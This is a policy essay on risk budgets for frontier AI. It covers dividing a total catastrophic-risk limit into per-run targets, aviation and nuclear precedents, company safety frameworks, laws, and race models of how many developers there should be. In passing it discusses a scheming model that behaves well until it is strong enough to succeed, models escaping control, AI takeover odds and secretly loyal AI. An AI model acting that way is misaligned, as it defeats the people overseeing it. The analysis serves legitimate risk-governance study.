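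Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that frontier AI lacks the limits on harm that make ordinary failures survivable. Bridge builders know in advance that a collapse may kill people but will not kill a billion. Leading AI developers discuss outcomes as extreme as human extinction. The Hugging Face case cannot settle the disagreement, because both sides would expect weaker models to cause recoverable accidents first.

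Recoverable failures can also add up. In Bostrom's example of easily made nuclear bombs, no single person could devastate civilisation, but hundreds could if each destroyed a city. Similarly, a world that could recover from any one AI-assisted attack might not recover from fifty in a year.

But a recoverable failure can serve as a warning. Suppose each run has a 1% risk of a decisive failure and some chance of an alarming but survivable accident. Suppose also that the first such accident lowers that 1% risk for all later runs. The table gives the total risk over 100 runs.

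| Chance of a warning per run | Warning halves later risk | Warning cuts later risk tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 63% |
| 1% | 55% | 46% |
| 5% | 45% | 23% |

Even frequent warnings with a strong effect leave a substantial risk, mostly because the decisive failure may come before the first warning. If the risk of decisive failure is 5% per run, that happens about one time in six.

How much people would change is harder to predict. Bostrom thinks governments could not ban glass just because a few physicists warned them about easily made nuclear bombs, but could probably find the political will once several cities had been destroyed. The cause would be obvious and the harm enormous, and enough of the world would remain to act.

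The real atomic bomb had a more mixed effect. After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, many of the scientists who had built it wanted international control, but they had little influence. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later, and the two superpowers' arsenals eventually grew to about 70,000 warheads. Still, no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and only nine states have them, partly because of treaties. The bombings showed what the weapon could do, which made rivals want it as well as fear it. A striking AI accident could also provoke both reactions if it revealed an ability that governments wanted.

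After the break-ins of 2026, Anthropic searched its test records within days of OpenAI's announcement. But less than two months later, all four developers involved released new models in the same week. The warning led them to examine how they ran their tests but did not noticeably reduce the exposure. That may have been a reasonable response to accidents that isolation would have prevented, but it suggests that a warning must be much worse, or more clearly implicate the models themselves, before companies stop building.

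The most dangerous failures may also give the least warning. A scheming model might behave well through years of ordinary use while waiting until it was strong enough to succeed. To get a warning, researchers would have to catch such a model in an experiment where it can do no harm. Davidson, who hoped for compelling experimental evidence of this kind, said in 2024 that there was essentially no evidence of power-seeking arising by default, and that strong evidence would make every project work much harder to detect and prevent it. The reader expected any such evidence to be murky and open to dispute, which would let each company decide that it did not apply to its own models.

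## Reliability targets and how to divide them among developers

People who cannot count on a warning before a decisive failure have to limit the risk in advance. A *risk budget* limits the total risk and divides it among developers, models or periods. Each share is a *reliability target*, the most risk that one developer, model or period may carry. Dividing the total is easy, but choosing it and predicting how many shares it will have to cover are harder.

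### From a total to a risk per run

Suppose a government will accept a total risk of 0.25%. It expects five developers to each carry out four runs a year for ten years, which makes 200 runs. Dividing 0.25% by 200 gives a target of 0.00125% per run, or one in 80,000. The exact formula, 1 − (1 − 0.0025)^(1/200), gives almost the same answer.

The target depends on guesses about the future, and the table changes them one at a time.

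| Change | Runs | Most risk allowed per run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | One in 80,000 |
| Fifteen developers instead of five | 600 | One in 240,000 |
| 58 runs a year in total, the 2026 pace of flagship releases | 580 | One in 232,000 |
| Forty years instead of ten | 800 | One in 320,000 |
| A total of 1% instead of 0.25% | 200 | One in 20,000 |

Dividing the total risk by the number of runs is safe even if the runs are not independent, because adding up the separate risks never understates the total. If a single common cause determined the outcome of every run, each could carry a risk of 0.25% and the total risk would still be 0.25%. A regulator who was sure of this could relax the target for each run 200-fold, but if the runs were actually independent, the total risk would be 39%.

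If the budget has to last forever, runs cannot all get the same share, because equal shares would eventually use it up. The government could instead allocate half the budget to the first decade, a quarter to the second, and so on. At 20 runs a year, the target would be one in 160,000 per run in the first decade and would halve each decade after that.

The shares within a decade need not be equal either. If 190 of the 200 runs produced modest models with a risk of one in a million each, together they would use less than a tenth of the budget. The ten most capable models could then carry a risk of about one in 4,300 each. Developers would find that target much easier to reach, but someone would have to know beforehand which models were modest.

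### How aviation arrived at one in a billion

The rule that Littlewood and Strigini quote for airliners, fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, comes from dividing a limit on all system failures among the individual failures that could be catastrophic. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency explains the calculation in AMC 25.1309, its guidance on aircraft systems. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators did not want new designs to do worse, so they limited serious accidents from all system failures combined to one per ten million hours. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 *failure conditions* that could be catastrophic, such as the loss of all flight controls, and divided the limit equally among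 them, which allows each one per billion hours.

The agency acknowledges that the figure of 100 is arbitrary. If a new design had 300 such conditions, all at the limit, its total risk would be three times what the regulators intended. The total they started from had a firmer basis, since it came from millions of hours of real flying. AI has no comparable record of catastrophes, so its total has to come from a judgement about how much risk people should accept.

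Aviation regulators set a numerical reliability target, and they also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. A similar rule for AI would reject a safety case that depended entirely on one safeguard, such as the isolation of a test environment, even if the estimated risk met the target.

A limit on crashes per flight hour still lets the total number of crashes grow with traffic. In 1997 a White House commission on aviation safety cited a Boeing forecast that, unless the accident rate fell, an airliner would crash somewhere in the world almost every week by 2015. The accident rate per flight hour had not risen, but people expected to fly much more, so the commission wanted the rate of fatal accidents cut by a factor of five within ten years.

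### From one reactor to the site and the fleet

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals in 1986. For someone living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents, with a similar rule for cancer. Because these risks are hard to calculate, the commission's staff use a simpler substitute, a target of less than one case of serious core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

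In the same policy statement, the commission said it wanted reasonable assurance that no severe core-damage accident would happen at any American plant. A hundred reactors that each just met the one in 10,000 target would have a 33% chance of at least one such accident in 40 years. A target that seems strict for one reactor can therefore be too weak for a whole country's reactors.

Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who had directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, thought the public would judge nuclear power by how often an accident happened anywhere in the world, so reactors would have to become safer as their number grew. A US government study in 1975 had estimated about one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, 100 reactors would have a meltdown every 200 years on average, and 5,000 would have one every four years. In the 1980s Weinberg promoted designs that would stay safe through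 basic physics, without relying on pumps or operators.

In 1988 safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency also set a target for each reactor of about one case of severe core damage per 10,000 years of operation for existing reactors and one per 100,000 years for future ones. Across 440 reactors, roughly the number in the world today, the first target would mean one such accident about every 23 years and the second one about every 227 years.

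Targets for each reactor also leave out dangers that reactors on the same site share. In 2011 one tsunami cut the power at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three of its six reactors melted down. People living nearby face the combined risk from the whole site. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation sets some targets for a single facility and others for the whole site. One target for the whole site is that the yearly risk of accidents there killing any particular person outside it should be below one in 10,000, and ideally below one in a million. Later in 2011 the American commission told its staff to study the combined risk from all the reactors and fuel stores on one site.

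Reactors, sites and fleets correspond fairly well to AI models, developers and the AI industry. A developer with ten models in use could meet a target for each model while imposing ten times that risk overall, and a thief who got past its security might steal the weights of all ten at once. However, a country can survive most reactor accidents, so a fleet can have a tolerable accident rate. For decisive failures, the AI industry needs a limit on the chance that even one ever happens.

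### A budget for the whole industry

Ryan Greenblatt proposed the 0.25% in the example in 2025, as a limit on the total existential risk the AI industry would ever create. Greenblatt discussed it mainly as a limit for one company, but thought that limiting companies separately didn't really make sense, because the total would then grow with the number of companies. The better system would be something like cap and trade, which governments use for air pollution. A regulator fixes the total, issues permits that add up to it, and lets companies buy and sell them. A company acting alone could imitate this by guessing its share of the industry and taking the same share of the 0.25%. A company that made up a fifth of the industry would have 0.05% for all the models it ever built.

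Greenblatt guesses that a developer under no outside pressure could acceptably go ahead once the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI is down to 0.25%, instead of waiting to reduce it further. This judgment is based on typical moral views, with extra weight on people in rich countries because they have more power. About 0.7% of all people die each year, as do about 0.2% of people under 50 in rich countries, and society might collapse for some other reason during the wait. Greenblatt weighs these harms against deaths from AI, the loss of human control over the future and the disruption that AI would bring. Greenblatt thinks an existential catastrophe from AI would kill slightly less than half of all people on average, so a 0.25% risk means an expected loss of about 0.12% of the population.

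This comparison works only if advanced AI would soon prevent many of the deaths that happen during a delay. Someone who expects less from AI medicine should accept less risk. So should someone who cares a great deal about future generations, because a few years' delay would do those generations little harm compared with extinction. Greenblatt is also sympathetic to a higher limit of about 1%. The figure is best read as one person's rough trade-off, and a fourfold change in it matters less than whether the limit covers a company or the industry.

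Greenblatt doesn't work out how the trading would function, but its appeal is that safety work would happen where it is cheapest. Suppose two developers each hold permits for a risk of one in 80,000 and each plan a run with twice that risk. One could remove nearly all its risk for $50 million, while the other would have to spend $1 billion to halve its own. If the first does the work and sells its permits to the second, the total stays within the cap at a small fraction of what it would cost without trading.

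Pollution permits work because instruments can measure what comes out of a chimney. Permits for catastrophic risk would depend on estimates, and every developer would gain from a low estimate. A regulator can also fine a polluter that exceeds its permits, but it could not fine a developer after human extinction. The regulator would therefore have to check the estimates before each run and refuse permission when it doubted them.

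The estimates would be rough. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) borrows methods from the nuclear and aerospace industries to produce absolute risk figures for AI systems. Because there is so little failure data, assessors using its method choose broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities. If each band spans a factor of ten and the lower ends add up to 0.25%, the real total could be as high as 2.5%. To be safe, a regulator would have to assume that each developer's risk is at the top of its band, which would reward developers for producing better evidence.

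Greenblatt does not expect companies to meet such a limit. If companies build AI within four years that outperforms the best human experts, Greenblatt thinks there is a less than 20% chance that they could make a convincing case for meeting the 0.25% limit. A 5% limit would be easier to defend but would probably still require security good enough to stop the most capable governments from stealing the model. Greenblatt also thinks that a company which believed it was imposing a 5% existential risk every year would probably carry on, because it would lose its place at the frontier if it stopped while others continued.

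### One per cent per company per month

*How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, includes a much higher limit. It describes four ways for the US government to slow AI development, and its ideal is a cap on the existential risk that each company may impose. Several outside assessors, with the same access as a company's employees, would each estimate the company's risk over a coming period, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates. A company over the limit would have to change what it was doing, perhaps by withdrawing a misaligned model or using a safer but less efficient design.

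In the group's example, three companies are at the frontier. At full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from automating all coding to outperforming top human experts at nearly all intellectual work, with a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over. With the cap in place, the US could reduce the chance of takeover to about 40% and still stay ahead of China. The group puts this at roughly 1% per company per month.

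The figures fit if the period lasts 18 months, because three companies would then operate for 54 company-months, and 1 − 0.99^54 is 42%. But the group gives 18 months as the length at full speed, and the cap is meant to slow things down. The group thinks slowing down in the US alone could gain about a year. That would extend the period to 30 months, and three companies at 1% per month would then have a total risk of 60%. To keep the total at 40%, the cap would have to fall to about 0.57% per month.

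Two extra companies would have the same effect as the extra year, since five companies over 18 months also make 90 company-months. Greenblatt objects to limits on individual companies for this reason. The government could address this objection by setting the total risk allowed each month and dividing it among however many companies there were.

The AI Futures Project calls its own risk threshold "enormously high" and contrasts it with aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour. The AI failure would be far worse than a plane crash. The project still thinks companies might struggle to get the risk as low as 1%, because AI would be improving so quickly. Companies would need plans ready for events such as a training run that produces a much more capable model than expected, and assessors would need to believe that managers would follow those plans.

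Greenblatt's budget spread over the same 54 company-months would allow about 0.005% per month, roughly 200 times less. Greenblatt asks how much risk people should accept if nothing forces them to hurry, while the AI Futures Project asks how low the US could push the risk without losing its lead. The group would tighten the limit if China regulated its own companies and relax it if China sped up. Such a limit can reduce the danger without making it acceptable, so a government that adopted one would need to avoid describing 1% per month as safe.

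The proposal also depends on the assessors. The AI Futures Project warns that companies would press them for low estimates and that a hostile government could use them to punish a company it disliked. METR, the research group that already examines several developers, has published a risk report, but without the numerical estimates the scheme would need. The AI Futures Project would therefore begin with rules that are easier to check, such as requiring companies to use 70% of their computing power to serve customers.

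### The case for judging developers by marginal risk

The budget and the monthly limit both count all the risk a developer imposes. Companies have increasingly turned to marginal risk, which counts only what one developer adds to the risk from others. If four competitors will build dangerous models regardless, a fifth developer cannot bring the total risk down to an acceptable level by stopping. It may also lose the money, models and influence it could have used to make the others safer.

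The earlier example of one careless developer among five shows how strong this argument can be. Each careful developer adds about 0.2% to the sum of the risks, while the careless one adds 20%. If a careful developer's safety research persuaded or helped the careless one to cut its risk by more than a hundredth, the world would be safer with the careful developer than without it.

Safety measures can also take enough computing power to affect competition between developers. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI introduced monitoring that checks every token its most capable models produce during certain kinds of training and use. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this takes about 20% extra computing power. A rival that skips the monitoring could use that computing power to build a better model.

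But every company can make this argument for itself. Greenblatt expects leaders of less responsible companies to reason the same way as leaders of more responsible ones, since each will be optimistic about how well its company would use its position. If all five developers in the example believed they were careful, all five would continue, including the one that was wrong.

Marginal risk is also counterintuitive when failures have a common cause. The table shows the earlier example of five developers, each with a 10% chance of producing a model that escapes control, assuming that one escape is enough for a catastrophe.

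| How the risk arises | Total risk | Fall in the total if one developer stops |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely separate | 41% | 6.6 percentage points |
| Half shared | 28% | 4.0 percentage points |
| Entirely shared | 10% | None |

In the bottom row, each developer could truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, although together they impose a 10% risk. The total would fall only if all five stopped. Greenblatt's way of counting avoids this problem. If a company's AI has a 5% chance of taking over, Greenblatt attributes the whole 5% to that company, even if another company's AI would have taken over in the same circumstances. In Greenblatt's analogy, three people who shoot someone at the same moment are all murderers. This method works well for assigning responsibility, but adding up the companies' figures would overstate the total risk.

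### Marginal risk in company policies

Anthropic originally framed its safety policy around absolute risk, as a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. Greenblatt noted in 2025 that the policy never defined "acceptable" and set no safeguards for the most dangerous future models. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July and explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If a careful company paused while others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

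Anthropic's policy now separates its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic recommends that every developer of highly capable models make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is low, but does not promise to do so unilaterally. Instead it promises regular risk reports, which Anthropic (2026) describes as quantifying risk across all its deployed models. Assessing the models together is closer to setting a target for a whole nuclear site than for a single reactor, though the policy sets no numerical limit on the total risk.

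Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its own systems' risks look smaller given the risks that other companies' AI will pose anyway. When it relies partly on this argument to proceed despite high industry-wide risk, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can normally approve the report by themselves, but if the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, must both approve it. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal risk is small.

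Some of Anthropic's stricter promises depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model able to automate AI research, and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case for safety. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its relevant competitors can make strong safety cases, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. Clear evidence of a lead would be hard to get with several developers releasing models in the same week, and the second promise doesn't apply if even one relevant competitor can't make a strong safety case.

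In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, expected some people to be upset that the company was moving away from hard commitments. He replied that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if others did not make similar ones. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the outside research group GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

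The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already allowed for marginal risk. When OpenAI's safety advisers judge whether safeguards are sufficient, they consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. If another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, provided it judges that this would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", announces the change, and keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

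The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the worst developer, but it ties OpenAI's standard to whichever developer is the worst. The framework also doesn't state how confident OpenAI has to be that its safeguards work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review from the time, concludes that without a level of assurance the framework "isn't much of a commitment". In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing framework to class Astra as the company's first model with critical hacking ability.

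### How small steps add up

In April 2026 David Krueger attacked the idea of marginal risk in AI policy. Krueger imagines a laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance every month of starting a pandemic, and argues that its conduct would not become acceptable if its staff learned that another laboratory was just as careless. Krueger also thinks the concept discourages cooperation, because developers that take each other's behaviour as given will not seek an agreement to all stop.

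Krueger's practical objection is that a developer can make the marginal risk of any release as small as it likes by releasing a slightly more dangerous model each time. Once the others have caught up, the new level of risk becomes the baseline for the next release. With several developers, the baseline rises faster. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% of its current level every month, the risk grows by about 10% a month and is 3.3 times as high after a year.

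OpenAI's first condition is open to this objection, since a long series of changes could greatly increase the overall risk even if no single change increased it meaningfully. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, raised a related problem with the first version of Anthropic's policy, under which the company assessed models one at a time. Several models that are each below the threshold for catastrophic risk might exceed it together. Kasirzadeh was partly concerned about attackers combining models that are individually safe, a danger that adding up the models' separate risks would not reveal.

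Krueger concedes that thinking about marginal effects is sometimes useful and that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a fair excuse, but doubts that it excuses endangering everybody's life. One reader objected that people at Anthropic justify their work by the good they think they can do, not by how little risk they add. Krueger replied that the criticism was of marginal risk as an official standard, not of anyone's personal reasons. The reader has a point, because Anthropic's policy does require an account of the benefits. But to argue that it makes the world safer, a company needs evidence about its effect on other companies, and showing that it is no worse than they are does not provide that.

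Krueger also says that regulators could limit how fast marginal risk may rise, but that nobody seems to have proposed such a limit for AI. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a rule of this kind for changes to how a reactor runs. Under its guidance, the Commission treats an increase of less than one in a million per year in the chance of core damage as very small. It considers increases up to ten times larger only if the reactor's total chance of core damage stays below about one in 10,000 per year, and it normally rejects larger increases. The reactor's owner must also track how the changes add up. An AI regulator could similarly let developers justify small changes by their marginal risk, as long as it measured every change from a fixed baseline and limited the total risk.

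### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to requiring a reliability target. Its AI Act obliges companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, which include large-scale harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that companies may sign to show that they comply. A company that signs must define its own criteria for acceptable risk, apply them to each model with a margin for error, and go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. The code sets no maximum probability of catastrophe.

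OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May to cover both the European code and California's law, shows how one company applies this. It describes tiers of ability for each kind of danger. In the top tier for hacking, for example, a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI then considers the safeguards and the scale and probability of harm, and does not deploy the model if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level. The tiers don't specify what probability of catastrophe OpenAI would accept. OpenAI makes the decision for each model without adjusting for the number of other models in the world.

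California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less. A large developer must publish its own framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and what it does if so. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating the law or the developer's own framework. But the law sets no maximum level of risk for a model, so a developer that accepted a high risk and described it honestly could comply.

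New York nearly went further. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned developers from deploying a frontier model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing changes with the legislature. The agreed version, which takes effect in January 2027, drops the ban and largely follows California's approach, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Even the original ban would have applied to each model separately and left courts to decide what "unreasonable" meant.

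None of these laws limits the total risk. Suppose European companies and regulators settled on one in 10,000 as an acceptable risk per model. At the 2026 pace of 58 flagship releases a year, the total risk would be about 0.6% over one year and 5.6% over ten, even if every developer complied. If the number of developers doubled and each released models at the same pace, the total would roughly double too, and no regulator would have grounds to refuse the newcomers.

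California collects some of the information needed for a limit on total risk, such as developers' summaries of the risk from internal use. From 2027, a state office will also publish combined figures on serious incidents each year. But the law does not require anyone to add up the risks.

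## How many frontier projects there should be

If somebody did add up the risks, a cap on the total would limit the number of runs more directly than the number of companies. Suppose people accept a total risk of 0.25% and the risk floor is 0.01% per run. Even perfect developers could then do only about 25 runs in total, however many companies shared them. At the 2026 pace of 58 flagship releases a year, they would reach that limit in about five months.

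Real developers would get fewer than 25 runs because their risk per run is above the floor. At an average risk of 0.05% per run, they would get five. But nobody has measured the floor for a frontier model, and if it were 0.001%, the same risk budget would allow 250 runs by perfect developers.

A government that trusted such figures could issue tradable permits for dangerous runs, rather than for risk, without deciding how many companies there should be. The number of companies would still matter because it affects how many runs developers want to do and how carefully they do each one.

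### What one more project adds

A *project* here is any company or government programme that trains its own frontier models. An extra project can add runs, put every project under more pressure to hurry, and raise the chance that at least one is reckless or badly mistaken. The table starts with five projects, each doing four independent runs a year with a 0.01% risk per run, and shows the effect of adding a sixth at the same pace.

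| Effect of the sixth project | Total risk per year |
|---|---|
| No sixth project | 0.20% |
| Four more runs at the same risk | 0.24% |
| Four more runs, and hurry raises everyone's risk per run by half | 0.36% |
| Four more runs, with a 10% chance that the newcomer is reckless and has a 1% risk per run | 0.63% |

The inputs are invented, but if careless developers are far more dangerous than careful ones, the extra training runs are likely to matter least. A newcomer may not add any runs, because if chips are scarce, it takes computing power from other developers, who may then train fewer models. But five rivals that want a model of a certain ability must each train one, while a merged project could train just one in total.

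### Recklessness and honest mistakes

If each project independently has a 10% chance of being reckless, the chance that at least one is reckless is 27% with three projects, 41% with five and 65% with ten.

A similar problem can arise even when nobody is reckless. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes several people who could each take an action that would affect everyone. They all want what is best for everyone, but their estimates of the action's value contain random errors, and the most optimistic person goes ahead. The chance that somebody takes a harmful action therefore grows with the number of people, just as the total risk grows with the number of runs. In one example, the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. A single person would wrongly act about 16% of the time, and at least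 one of four people would do so about half the time.

One of their historical cases is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could set off an enormously powerful chain reaction. He at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which led to the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

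Rotblat made an honest judgement about the common good, whereas a reckless company knows that it is endangering other people, or avoids finding out. The difference matters because well-meaning developers can solve much of the problem themselves, by sharing their evidence or raising their standards. A reckless company won't do this, so somebody else has to stop it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much higher the standard should be in a case where the true values also vary with a standard deviation of 1. Someone acting alone should go ahead if the estimated value is above zero. One of two people should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and one of four for an estimate above 1. Similarly, a company could ask whether it would still consider a release safe if it learned that four equally well-informed companies had decided against a release.

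The curse also requires that one actor can cause the harm alone, even if the others hold back. This fits publishing a dangerous model's weights, which nobody can undo, better than it fits training, which all the leading companies are already doing.

The chance of error also compounds when any one party can block a good plan. If a treaty to slow AI needed approval from five governments, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the treaty would fail 41% of the time.

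An online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, objects that people who acted against the consensus have also done a great deal of good, and that Bostrom and colleagues concede the historical record does not clearly support their principle. The objection is weaker for decisive failures, which the historical record could not include because nobody would survive to record them.

### How competition affects care

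Researchers have built several mathematical models of how much competition makes developers hurry. The best known is in *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013; journal version 2016). They assume that *n* teams are racing to build the first powerful AI and that only the winner's AI matters. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

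The teams also have some *enmity*, *e*, towards one another. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who builds a safe AI. At 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But the cut also makes its victory more dangerous, and because it would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway, this lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The two effects balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*, and adding teams never lowers it.

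The table uses their formulas with an enmity of 0.5. When μ is 1, going from the lowest skill to the highest helps a team in the race as much as going from full safety precautions to none. When μ is 6, skill counts six times as much, so a team gains less by skimping on safety.

| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 6, two teams | μ = 6, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
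| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 8.1% | 19% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger. When teams know everyone's capability, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows, and leads shrink as teams join. The exception is in the middle row at μ = 6, where teams know only their own capability. These teams take risks when they are weak, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams.

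AI developers today are probably closer to the bottom row. They publish test results and can try one another's products, though they hide some internal models. Armstrong and colleagues think splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and only if the separated teams somehow forgot what they knew about one another.

Enmity makes teams take risks, so reducing it could make disaster less likely without removing any team. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) suggests that developers promise to give away part of any enormous profits. Teams would then mind losing less, because the winner would keep less. Suppose the five teams in the bottom row at μ = 1 each pledged half their winnings to causes they all value, rating the donations only 20% as bad as a disaster. By the paper's formula, the effective enmity would fall from 0.5 to about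 0.28 and the chance of disaster from 67% to 49%. The developers would have to trust the promise, and a winner with very powerful AI might be able to break it.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, study how long the race lasts. Developers who ignore safety work *s* times as fast as careful ones, but each has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its gains. Developers gradually copy whichever strategy pays best. In a short race for a huge prize, there are three possible outcomes:

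- If *p* is below 1 − 1/*s*, developers ignore safety and are better off on average for doing so.
- If *p* is between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), they ignore safety although they would all be better off being careful.
- If *p* is higher still, they are careful without anyone making them.

If unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast, the boundaries are at 33% and 78%. Regulation helps only between these boundaries, and below 33% it can do harm by delaying the benefits. In a long race, where earnings along the way matter more than the final prize, careful strategies tend to win. Han and colleagues report that the pattern holds for more than two developers.

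Accepting a 33% chance of disaster makes sense only if the disaster is a business failure. In this model, developers lose their gains in a disaster, and even in the version with wider damage, they share the loss. If a disaster could kill everyone, the lower boundary would fall almost to zero, and regulation would help at nearly every level of risk up to 78%.

### The number of labs and the speed of progress

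*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) varies the number of developers directly. Its model covers the period from when AI automates machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time, but arriving sooner improves a lab's chance of commercial leadership. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

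With three labs, each counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds. Each lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. If one rule bound all three, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough to justify the month for them jointly.

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
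| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The figures for three racing labs are assumptions. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project's worked example, and makes the commercial contest just strong enough for three labs to choose 50%. The model then calculates what the other arrangements would do if those assumptions were right. With a lower starting risk of 25%, the common rule has a smaller benefit and brings the risk down to about 4%.

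The common rule nearly halts capability research, since the labs spend almost nothing on it. Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months, so they still reach their goal. If the rule could delay them by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe would be 47%.

In the table, Gan assumes that the industry's total danger at any given speed stays the same however many labs there are, so adding labs increases only the pressure to hurry. When each lab adds its own danger, labs may slow down as more join, but the total risk still rises with every lab up to five. Going from three labs to two lowers the risk by 22 percentage points, while a common rule for three labs lowers it by 69. A government that could enforce such a rule would reduce the risk much more that way than by closing one lab.

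One lab slowing down alone reduces the risk less than a common rule does. If one of the three labs slowed to the pace the rule would set, its rivals would cut the share of their computing power used for research from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction the rule achieves when it binds everyone, but it is still large for one company to make.

The prize of commercial leadership also has a large effect. If it didn't depend on speed, three separate labs would take 55 months and face a 12% risk, which supports the idea of sharing the winnings. But the prize and each lab's disregard for the danger to others amplify each other, so the share of their combined effect attributed to the prize depends on which one Gan removes first. On average it is 65%, or 44% if the starting risk is 25%.

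Gan acknowledges the model's limits. Labs choose one pace and keep to it, labs don't react to an opponent's visible lead, and the amount of safety research is fixed. No one considers harm to people outside the labs, even when choosing the common rule, so a rule that counted everybody's losses could be stricter.

A common rule also needs enforcement, since every lab would gain by secretly speeding up. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) studies firms that would each prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stopped. When they can't monitor one another well, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each holds out in the hope that others will give up first. Having fewer projects could make monitoring easier.

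### The case against a single project

Even if two labs are safer than three, one may not be safer than two. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Davidson and Hadshar argue that merging the Western projects would probably do more harm than good, mainly because they worry it would concentrate power, though they are very uncertain.

Rival projects employ people with the expertise to notice wrongdoing elsewhere and an incentive to expose it. Without rivals, the leaders of a single project might find it easier to build AI that is secretly loyal to them. A single project would also have less reason to sell its best systems, because no competitor would take its customers, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would probably work more closely with the US government than several projects could, and a small group that controlled both the project and the government might seize power,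 perhaps permanently. Davidson and Hadshar think a well-designed project could have formal limits on its power, but they ask what would stop the project from ignoring those limits once it was strong enough.

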